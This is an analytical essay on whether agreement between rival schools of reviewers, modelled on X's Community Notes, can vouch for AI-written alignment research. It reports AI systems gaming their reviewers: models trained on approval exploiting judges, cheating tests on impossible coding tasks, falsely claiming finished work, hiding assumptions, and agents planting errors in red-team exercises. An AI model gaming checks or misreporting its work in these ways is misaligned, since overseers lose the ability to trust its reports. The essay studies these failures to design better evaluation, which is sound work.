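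In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) deployed a language model that wrote 1,614 notes on X over three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI's notes more helpful on average. After adjustment for differences between raters and notes, the AI's advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human-written ones. The AI usually submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, and the penalty for having few ratings lowered their scores.

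Brad Miller, Jay Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026, and 52% of those that raters approved for display. X trained one of its models on what raters had previously found helpful. Other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve, and delete notes whose first few ratings are poor. People still decide which notes appear, and the system uses their time efficiently, since its notes received only 22% of all ratings. But these figures measure approval, so we can't tell from them whether the writer has become more accurate or has merely learned what raters like.

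### Notes that X never displays

X displays only about one note in ten. According to Laprevotte, it displayed 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that users created between November 2025 and August 2026. X leaves most of the others undecided instead of rejecting them as unhelpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters had reached a consensus on 11.5% of notes, and the rest remained in a category called "needs more ratings".

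Many of these undecided notes seem as good as the ones people see. Laprevotte tested a rule that would display a note if its ratings from both sides were at least as favourable, on eight measures, as those of five notes X had displayed before. The rule would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks users to rate randomly chosen notes, which avoids the bias of people who seek out posts they care about. These users found the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X's rule selected and 90.8% for all the notes X displayed. The new rule would therefore display many more helpful notes but slightly lower the average rating.

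X leaves some good notes undisplayed because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that passed every other main check but had too low an intercept. About a third of them had enough average approval and only needed more ratings. Many will never get them, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. Alignment research has far fewer raters than X, so a rule that penalized papers for having few ratings in the same way would leave most of them undecided, however good they were.

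A language model could fill the gap by predicting what each side would approve. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a feed that used a model to find political posts that the average Republican and the average Democrat would both value. The researchers did not systematically validate the model's judgements. Anyone who simulated the schools of alignment research would first have to show that the model's predictions matched what real members approve.

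Controversy is another reason notes go undisplayed. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had displayed 27.2% of notes about scams, 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines, and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. So the high accuracy found in the *JAMA* study is compatible with a rule that leaves most vaccine notes unseen, including many accurate ones. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that the rule can suppress corrections of politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

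Some notes also disappear after X has displayed them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) traces many of these cases to negative ratings from a small group of raters who usually disagree with the note's earlier supporters. These raters may have noticed real problems or objected to a correction of their own side. The same doubt would arise if theorists rejected a paper that empirical researchers had praised.

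The pattern also appears outside Community Notes. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple bridging rule raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. Both effects could occur in alignment research. Papers that pass would be better on average and more likely to concern uncontroversial questions, such as how to keep test data separate from training data. The disputed question of whether results on today's models apply to much more capable ones would get less attention, although readers need more help with it.

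### What a rejection means for a paper

A paper's failure to win unanimous support is only weak evidence against it. In the running example, a paper has a 30% chance of being sound before the schools rate it. If it fails a two-school rule, which rejects 51% of sound papers, that chance falls to about 19%. If it fails a four-school rule, which rejects 76% of sound papers, the chance falls only to about 25%.

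The losses become more serious if they fall mainly on one kind of paper. Requiring every school's endorsement can turn a mild bias against new methods in each school into a strong one overall. Suppose each school endorses 70% of sound papers that use familiar methods, but only 50% of equally sound papers that use new ones. With one school, the familiar work is 1.4 times as likely to pass. With two schools, 49% of the familiar papers pass and 25% of the new ones, so the familiar work is about twice as likely to pass. With four schools, the figures are 24% and 6%, and the familiar work is nearly four times as likely to pass.

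*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues, found in an experiment that expert reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. The team randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by how far a proposal combined subjects that earlier publications had not combined.

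The reviewers may still have been right, since many new ideas fail. They were also judging proposals, so the result applies more directly to which research to fund than to whether finished papers are sound. The second finding complicates the argument that a rival's approval is worth more than an ally's. If experts are hardest on work they know well, perhaps because they see more of its faults, a distant school may sometimes approve a paper because it missed problems that the paper's own school would notice.

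Rejecting novel work can also harm later research. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled scientists who must choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses the method that currently looks better, and learns from their own results and their colleagues'. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the group settles quickly, but a few unlucky early results can make them all abandon the better method. Nobody then produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that share fewer results disagree for longer, but they are more likely to end up with the better method.

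For example, suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Two teams each try the new method ten times and drop it if it works in fewer than half of the trials. If they decide separately, there is only a 3% chance that both will drop it. If they pool their twenty trials and apply the same rule, the chance is 13%. But deciding separately also makes it more likely that a worse method stays in use. If the new method works only 40% of the time, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the separate teams will keep using it, compared with 24% if they pool their results.

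Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that Zollman's effect appears only under limited conditions, mainly when the group is small, results are scarce and the two methods are almost equally good. Much of alignment research fits the first two conditions fairly well. But alignment researchers, unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, often can't count successes, so pursuing both approaches won't necessarily show which is better.

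Zollman's models are a reason not to fund only research that every school endorses, but they are a weaker objection to using endorsement to decide which results to rely on. A company could require agreement between schools before using a paper in its case that a model is safe, while funders continue to support work that only one school believes in.

### Can scoring within topics fix this?

The bridging rule is meant to be strict. Wojcik and colleagues accepted that they would miss good notes in order to display fewer bad ones. X rightly labels most of the notes it doesn't display as undecided, not wrong. A score for alignment papers could do the same, and report how many members of each school had rated a paper so that readers could tell whether the schools disagreed about it or few people had rated it.

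Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to take the topic into account when topics are controversial. A platform could, for example, compare notes about Gaza with each other rather than with notes about scams, and display the best notes on each topic. In alignment research, papers on the theory of goals would be compared with each other rather than with papers on leaked test data. This would prevent topics that are easy to agree on from filling all the available places.

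It would also change what a high rank means. In the example with three papers, the theory paper has an intercept of only 0.15, yet it might be the least divisive paper on its topic. Topping that list would not mean that both schools thought it sound. Lowering the threshold for a controversial topic reduces accuracy only slightly if raters have been rejecting good work for partisan reasons. If the topic attracts more bad work, or the evidence is harder to interpret, a lower threshold would let more errors through. These cases can't be told apart from ratings alone, so someone would have to check a sample of the rejected papers by other means.

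Another approach keeps the same threshold but learns a separate axis of opinion for each topic. Two researchers may be opponents on interpretability and allies on debate, so their agreement should count for more on interpretability. X already runs some topic-specific models alongside its main one, but the share of notes it displays still varies more than fourfold between scams and Gaza. Separate axes also need many ratings on every topic. With a few hundred raters spread over a dozen topics, the algorithm might be unable to distinguish a real division between schools from the habits of two or three reviewers.

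## What happens when research is written to win agreement?

X's AI writer learns from what raters approve. A company could train a model to write alignment papers in the same way, rewarding it for each paper that two rival schools both endorse. In the running example so far, researchers wrote the papers for reasons other than winning the schools' agreement. A model trained to win that agreement may get better at satisfying reviewers without getting better at research.

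### When the errors move

In the running example, 300 of 1,000 papers are sound, and b is the share of unsound papers with a flaw that every school misses. If b is 0.1 and papers with hidden flaws always pass, 54% of the papers that two schools endorse are sound. Now suppose the writer learns from training to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss, and b rises to 0.5. The two schools still both endorse 147 sound papers, but the number of unsound papers they both endorse rises from about 127 to about 382. Only 28% of the papers they both endorse are now sound, compared with 30% of all papers.

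Agreement stops being evidence when the two schools endorse the same share of unsound papers as of sound ones:

b + (1 − b) × 0.09 = 0.49

This happens when b is about 0.44, and above that threshold agreement counts against a paper. With four schools, the threshold is about 0.23, because four schools seldom all approve a sound paper. If papers with hidden flaws look only as good as sound ones, agreement becomes weaker evidence as b rises but never counts against a paper. In that case, at a b of 0.5, 42% of the papers that two schools endorse would be sound.

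These figures assume that training leaves the share of sound papers at 30%. Training might raise that share, since doing better research is one way to satisfy reviewers. If b rose to 0.5 but 60% of all papers were now sound, 57% of the endorsed papers would be sound. That is slightly better than before training, but only because the writer improved, and an endorsed paper would be less likely to be sound than one picked at random.

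A simple model combines both effects. Suppose a writer produces papers in batches. Some papers are sound, some have hidden flaws and some have visible flaws, and each new batch has these in the same proportions as the papers that both schools endorsed from the previous batch.

| Batch | Papers that are sound | Unsound papers with a hidden flaw | Papers that both schools endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
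| 1 | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| 2 | 54% | 55% | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 93% | 72% |
| 4 | 33% | 99% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 90% |

The first round of training removes most of the visible flaws, as intended, and nearly doubles the share of sound papers. After that, few visible flaws remain, but each school still rejects 30% of sound papers and no papers with hidden flaws, so papers with hidden flaws gradually replace sound ones. Endorsements rise steadily throughout, so anyone tracking only endorsements would miss the decline.

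If papers with hidden flaws were only as pleasing as sound ones, the share of sound papers would instead climb to 81% and stay there. The decline therefore depends on some unsound papers being more pleasing. That is plausible because an honest paper has to report its failed experiments and the limits of its method.

Real training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ideal result of such training, in which each output's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the output's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If a kind of flawed paper scores one point higher than sound papers, training multiplies its frequency relative to sound papers by e^(1/λ). That is 2.7 times when λ is 1 and 55 times when λ is 0.25,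 so a small shared bias can have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

### Why the remaining errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute expect errors to move this way even if AI agents are not trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to study the next, producing an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The estimate can be wrong because a paper contains an unnoticed error or because people combined correct papers badly.

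Human researchers also want approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training pushes AI agents harder to seek it. Feedback removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. Reviewers from different schools may all miss such mistakes because they learned to review research done by people.

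Agents could also produce more papers than reviewers have time to read carefully, and eventually arguments that people cannot follow. If agents start to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that tries to improve scores on it.

Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary work, because cheating is the only way to appear to succeed at an impossible task. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such errors are often easy to catch today, but expect them to become harder to catch as tasks become more difficult.

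Correct papers can mislead too, as in their example of ten papers that all rest on the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI system's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that if it is, the papers would have looked just as reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher.

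Choosing reviewers from rival schools may reduce the biases that reviewers share but not the errors that agents share, and agents trained against one reward model will all inherit its biases. Bowkis and colleagues think that better-trained judges and structured deliberation would help but probably not be enough, because human judgement is limited. They do not test this, and how much improved review would help is an open question.

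### What happened when models trained on approval

The closest experiment in alignment research is Ye and Benton's, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained to plan experiments while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Because the expert was expensive to consult, Ye and Benton also tried having Haiku 4.5 grade the plans using the expert's instructions. At first, both graders' scores rose. Within a few hundred training steps, the expert's scores began to fall while Haiku 4.5's kept rising. Stopping when the expert's scores peaked, which required consulting the expert, achieved only 39% of the improvement from training on the expert's scores directly.

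This over-optimisation happened more suddenly than in a parallel experiment on short stories. Its timing could vary a lot between runs, and it was hard to reverse. Retraining the grader on fresh expert reports every 250 steps avoided the problem and recovered the full improvement.

The short-story experiment also suggests that a judge's past record can be misleading. Ye and Benton compared graders that had learned from different rounds of expert feedback. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on stories by a model that had barely begun training. Once the model had trained against them for several hundred steps, graders from later rounds agreed with the expert consistently better than those from earlier rounds. In the same way, two schools might judge human-written papers well and still do badly on papers by a model that has learned to win their agreement.

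Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and the expert's score was their only measure of success. The experiment therefore shows a model exploiting mistakes that a stronger model can detect. It cannot reveal flaws that Opus 4.5 also misses or show whether the planned experiments would have worked.

A panel of graders might be harder to exploit than one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores are combined. The best ensembles had five members, each trained from scratch with a different random starting point. When such an ensemble picked the best of many summaries, a larger reward model preferred its choice to the original model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85% when a single reward model picked.

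But the ensembles did not prevent five unwanted changes in the outputs. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the data people had rated. Training for good summaries doubled both their length and the amount of copied text. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that when outputs move far from the data the reward models learned from, all the models can score them wrongly in the same way. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that adding models to an ensemble brings the result closer to the ideal if the models' errors are unbiased, but that the problem persists if the models share errors.

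Using models from different developers does not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained to solve school maths problems, with approval from a panel of four models from four developers, including itself, as the reward. Its accuracy improved at first, then declined while the panel's approval kept rising. This is a better test than Ye and Benton's because the problems have known answers, though small language models may share more mistakes than rival schools do.

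Judges that reason before giving a score help somewhat. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared them with judges that don't. Models trained against either kind eventually earned very high scores from the judge they were trained against, while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Those scores fell less sharply when the training judge had reasoned first.

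Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement within a panel cannot reveal an error all the judges share. If every judge scores a paper one point too high, the scores are the same as if the paper were one point better and the judges were right. Only outside evidence about the paper's quality can distinguish the two cases.

They also show how searching through more drafts makes a panel less reliable. Suppose a writer submits the best-scoring of K drafts. If the panel's errors are normally distributed and average zero, its score for that draft will on average exceed the draft's true quality by no more than:

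√(2v × ln K)

Here v is the variance of the panel's average error. For one judge with a variance of 1 and 32 drafts, the limit is 2.6 points. With four such judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 2.1. If the writer then searches through 1,000 drafts, it rises to 2.9, so the extra drafts more than cancel the benefit of the extra judges.

Afrin and Shihab then had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The answers came from a small model that was right about 3% of the time. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 37%. Scoring each answer by its harshest judge, which resembles requiring every school's endorsement, gave 10.8%. These differences are too small to say which rule is best, but combining five judges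 beat a typical single judge by about three percentage points.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that leaving disputed cases out of training may remove those in which one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem. The organiser could instead count any single school's rejection as a failure, which would keep those cases but also penalise sound papers that one school wrongly rejects. Judges' doubts can be as harmful as their mistaken approval. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model can learn to withhold correct answers it knows because its judge distrusts answers of that kind, and using a panel of judges does not remove a doubt that they all share. A model trained on endorsements might likewise stop proposing sound ideas that every school finds implausible.

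### How a writer could please every school

Suppose a model is writing the paper on the lie-detecting probe and needs both the empirical researcher and the theorist of agents to approve.

Writing to win agreement could make the conclusion vague. "Probes can contribute to the detection of deception" is hard to reject, because the empirical researcher can read it as a claim about today's models and the theorist can read it as a remark about lies told on command. Eisenstein and colleagues saw something similar when training for factual accuracy removed numbers from summaries, since a summary with less detail has less to get wrong. Research papers might lose detail in the same way, but this is conjecture. A narrow claim, such as "the probe caught 95% of these lies", is not vague, because it is clear what would make it false.

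The model could also choose uncontroversial topics. X displays notes about scams far more often than notes about Gaza, so a writer rewarded for approval has a reason to write about scams. A model writing alignment papers might likewise write about leaked test data and avoid the question of whether results apply to more capable systems. This is also conjecture. More of the papers might be correct, but they would leave the most disputed questions unanswered.

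A third way to win agreement is to use each school's vocabulary. The paper could report error rates for empirical researchers and discuss "goals" and "agency" for theorists, without connecting the two. Related biases are well documented in language models that act as judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Judges can favour answers that are long, that flatter, or that vouch for their own quality, and training can increase these features instead of true quality. But it is conjecture that a model would learn to flatter two rival schools in the same paper.

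Finally, the model could leave out assumptions that its argument needs. The probe paper, for example, may depend on the assumption that a model's internal states are much the same in a test as in ordinary use. Stating this invites objections, while a reviewer who already believes it will not notice that it is missing. Bowkis and colleagues report a related kind of omission, in which current models oversell incomplete work. It is conjecture that a model would learn which assumptions its reviewers share and leave those unstated.

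People can make this mistake even when no one is trying to please them. A comment on a forum summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares it to how analysts priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The analysts estimated how likely the loans were to default together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each calculation was reasonable if prices kept rising, but all of them failed when prices fell.

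### Can evaluation improve fast enough?

Carlsmith is more optimistic because people don't have to automate all alignment research at once. They could first build agents for research that experiments can test, then use those agents to find better ways to evaluate the conceptual work. For example, the agents could run many experiments on whether debate helps judges spot errors, or improve the tools that read a model's internal states. Carlsmith expects companies to invest in this anyway, since they face similar problems when they automate other sciences.

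Carlsmith also points out that people evaluate the process behind research as well as the finished paper. They trust a colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. Similar evidence about an AI agent, from its behaviour elsewhere or its internal states, would be especially useful if the agent was trained to please reviewers. That training does not directly train it to pass these other checks, so they may still be informative when the reviewers' approval no longer is.

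The plan depends on whether methods that catch errors in testable research also catch them in conceptual research. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is harder to establish without an agreed answer to compare with. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more pessimistic and argues that people can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Alignment may offer neither advantage, so it may be inherently harder to automate. Bowkis and colleagues add that even the testable work involves judgement. For instance, an agent that searches for a model's faults must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

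Another reply in the comments on the forum summary is that readers will know AI-written research contains errors, even if they can't tell where, and will trust all of it less. Millions of papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm is wasted work rather than false confidence. In the running example, a reader who knew that b had reached 0.5 would give the schools' agreement almost no weight, and so would not be misled.

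But Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that readers cannot learn from the reviews alone how much to discount endorsements. The right discount also changes as training continues. In the table of batches, two endorsements are evidence of soundness in the first batch but evidence against it in every later one.

Another commenter, who works on testing physical AI systems, thinks engineers can turn some of these judgements into measurements. They can list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests covered, and add any they later find they missed. The commenter accepts that this does not show whether a test is relevant to alignment or how to combine correlated evidence. But it would leave fewer claims for which readers have to rely on reviewers' agreement.

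## How could the value of agreement be measured and raised?

The running example assumes that each school endorses 70% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones. Nobody has measured these rates for alignment researchers, or the share of flaws that every school misses. Researchers have measured how often experts agree when they judge the same work, which is easier to measure.

### Two committees, one set of papers

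In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

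| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same figure if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 50% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees did better than chance, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. When the 2021 organisers showed the committees' chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs said in 48% of their replies that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. The conference rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them. A second panel can therefore catch errors even when its reviewers come from the same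 pool as the first panel's. The experiment could not measure how many flaws both committees missed.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 papers in the running example have long reference lists, and each committee accepts 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The committees will agree to accept 210 papers and split on 420, exactly as the two schools do, even if the length of a reference list has nothing to do with soundness. Someone who saw only the verdicts could not tell whether they were based on soundness or on the length of the reference lists.

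Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with later citations. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the scores of 414 accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citation counts. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying the best ones. However, citations measure influence, and an unsound paper can be influential.

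Reviewers can also come to agree more without judging better. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, studied public ratings at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated the process, changing scores as real reviewers with similar starting scores had changed theirs, but giving the simulated reviewers no new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that many independent reviewers would have ranked in the top 32% fell from 61% to 58%. Such a ranking is not the same as being sound, and the simulation leaves out anything real reviewers may learn from a reply. At NeurIPS in 2021, however, discussion barely raised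 the correlation between the two committees, from 0.575 to 0.586.

### Agreement about arguments

Conference reviewers judge novelty and interest as well as soundness. Cooper and colleagues' LMCA dataset of rated critiques separates these judgements more carefully. It had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts by August 2026 (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

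Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much the original argument depends on the claims under attack, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of confidence that a reader who found the argument convincing should lose. If both scores are 0.5, for example, the reader should become a quarter less confident. The other scores are for correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue, and overall quality. Appeals to authority add no strength, so a critique of dualism that reports only that most philosophers reject it gets a strength score of 0.

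To find out how far raters agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate all 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The raters scored the critiques without seeing each other's scores, then discussed the scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings. The organisers told them to change a score only because of the arguments, never just because others disagreed.

On a combined measure of all the scores, the raters' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their last ratings by 0.06 to 0.07. Both discussion and rechecking helped. Emery Cooper, the main rater, cut her difference from 0.12 to 0.08 by rechecking most of her scores before she saw anyone else's. She could consult language models' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they added little to rereading.

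Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views of how much detail a refutation needs. Raters settled nearly all of them, and largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. In one of the three large disagreements that remained, the argument was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Raters disagreed about whether the argument had already allowed for that objection, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

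LMCA scores a language model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, as Epoch AI explains. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.85. If each expert's rating were the true value plus random error, two experts who each correlated at 0.85 with the truth would correlate at 0.85², or 0.72, with each other. That is higher than the figures for the NeurIPS committees, but LMCA is an easier test. Many of its model-written critiques are weak, while the team's own long ones are almost always strong, and raters agree more easily when quality varies widely. Raters could also often tell that a model had written a critique, although the rating form hid its source.

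The estimate of 0.85 also assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated. If they all found the same bad argument convincing, both their agreement and the estimated ceiling would rise. Shared errors are a real possibility because the raters are such a close-knit group. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, and the four people who rated the whole test set all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more about which examples are intuitive.

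### What a cross-school version would add

A cross-school version would give the same critiques to several members of each school and compare agreement within schools with agreement between them. Suppose scores correlated at 0.8 between raters from the same school and at 0.5 between raters from different schools. In a simple model, half of the variation in scores would then come from something that every school responds to, 30% from something that only the rater's own school responds to, and 20% from the individual rater. The separate scores would also help to show what the schools disagree about. An empirical researcher and an agent theorist might agree that a critique of the lie-detecting probe is correct, but disagree about whether it attacks anything central.

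The workload would be manageable for short arguments. Four raters from each of five schools would need to make 1,040 ratings to cover 52 critiques, which would take 90 to 260 hours at five to fifteen minutes each. The same panel would need about 3,100 hours to review 52 whole papers, assuming three hours a review, the working figure that Arbuzov and colleagues use. Even this study would not show whether the quality that every school responds to is soundness.

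A model could make some of these ratings cheaply. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to predict LMCA's expert scores. Its error was measured by how often it put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert had scored far apart. Across five tests on unseen critiques, training closed about half of the gap in error between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. In one of these tests, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after it, and to 0.053 when training ran four times as long.

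Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. The judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than the experts' taste in phrasing. But it learned mainly from one person's ratings, so it would also learn that person's blind spots. Separate judges for each school could predict which papers the schools will disagree about, provided that someone checked each judge's predictions against real members of its school. Training a model with such judges as the reward would bring back over-optimisation, and the researchers expect the model to search for weaknesses in the judge.

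### Tests with known answers

To learn whether agreement tracks soundness, someone has to give the schools papers whose soundness is already known.

**Planted flaws.** A tester could take papers that appear to be sound, add a flaw to copies of half of them, and send the papers to reviewers from every school. For example, the tester could alter a copy of the probe paper so that some of the test data also appears in the training data. The share of altered papers that a school endorses estimates how often it endorses unsound papers, which is 30% in the running example. The share of unaltered papers it endorses estimates the same rate for sound papers, which is 70%. The share of altered papers that every school endorses helps to estimate b, the share of unsound papers with a flaw that all the schools miss. If every school always endorses papers with such a flaw, the schools would unanimously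 endorse the following numbers out of 100 altered papers.

| Number of schools | If b is 0 | If b is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 37 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 |

With four schools, the difference would be easy to see. The test could also show whether papers with hidden flaws merely look sound or look better than sound papers. If reviewers endorse the probe paper more often with the leaked data than without it, unanimous praise may be a warning sign.

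Bowkis and colleagues propose a version for research by AI agents. One team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, a second team tries to find them with the help of other agents, and the organisers record which kinds of error the second team misses.

Testers can plant only the flaws they think of. A tester who believes that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use will never plant a flaw that depends on models behaving differently, so the test will probably underestimate b. Showing that b is very small also takes many papers. For 99% confidence in unanimous endorsement, no more than about three in 700 unsound papers can have a hidden flaw. To be 95% sure of this, a tester would need to plant about 700 flaws, and each would have to be caught by at least one school. At three hours a paper for each of four schools, the reviewing would add up to more than four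 years of full-time work.

Reviewers could instead judge real papers whose conclusions later work has confirmed or overturned, without knowing the outcome. The test could include the early finding, since largely overturned, that training on a little good advice reverses emergent misalignment. The reviewers' judgments would provide estimates of both endorsement rates on mistakes that researchers actually make, including some that no tester would have thought to plant.

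Researchers can hide a published paper's history from reviewers. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts how Peters and Ceci, in a 1982 study, resubmitted twelve psychology articles to the journals that had already printed them, using invented low-status affiliations. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight. The study shows how much verdicts can change, though the invented affiliations may explain some of the change, and the hidden "answer" was only that an earlier panel had approved the article. Hiding a well-known result from alignment researchers would be harder because their field is small. Hiding outcomes from language models is easier, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data end.

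This test, too, can underestimate b, because it includes only flaws that somebody eventually found. Suppose 70 of the 700 unsound papers have hidden flaws and the other 630 have ordinary ones. If later work exposes half of the ordinary flaws but only a tenth of the hidden ones, the test set will contain 315 papers with ordinary flaws and seven with hidden flaws. The measured b would be about 2% instead of 10%.

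Before a team runs an experiment, members of each school could forecast whether the result will support the paper's claim. For example, the theorist and the empirical researcher might predict whether the probe will still work on a model that lies in pursuit of a goal it acquired in training. Predicting that the claim will hold counts as endorsing it. After the experiments, we can estimate the 70% from the share of true claims that each school expected to hold, and the 30% from the share of false ones. We can estimate b from the false claims that every school expected to hold. Nobody can know the results in advance, and they might expose an assumption that everyone shared, as some results did in the forecasting tournament.

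But reviewers who correctly forecast an experiment's result may still misjudge what it implies. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a related plan to train agents to predict the outcomes of honesty tests, in the hope that the agents will become better at designing such tests. They point out that this can work no better than the tests themselves. If a test does not measure honesty, someone who predicts every result correctly may still know little about whether the model is honest.

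All three tests concern questions that somebody has answered or soon will. A school that catches 70% of statistical errors might catch almost none of the errors in arguments about systems much more capable than today's. Testers could reduce this problem by reporting the rates separately for each kind of claim, so that readers at least don't trust a school's verdict on the nature of goals because of its good record on leaked data. For claims about future systems, the most relevant record might be a school's past predictions about models much more capable than any that existed at the time. Each new generation of models would add a few cases.

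### Getting more from the same raters

Organisers can improve a panel's verdicts without knowing how reliable those verdicts are. The simplest step is to collect private ratings, with reasons, before any discussion. LMCA keeps every original score when a rater changes it, so a reader can use the first ratings to measure independent agreement and the last ones as the group's best judgement. Bowkis and colleagues mention a similar process, the Delphi method, as a way to improve human review. Experts answer privately, an organiser circulates the answers and reasons, usually without names, and the experts then revise their answers.

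Written reasons show whether two reviewers endorsed the same conclusion and which flaws each looked for, but they may not fully explain a verdict. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model reproduce nine experts' scores for business proposals. For seven of the nine, the model matched the expert's scores less closely when it was given the expert's stated criteria as well as basic facts about their background than when it was given the background facts alone. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Written reports did help Ye and Benton's reward model, but the expert that wrote them was a language model.

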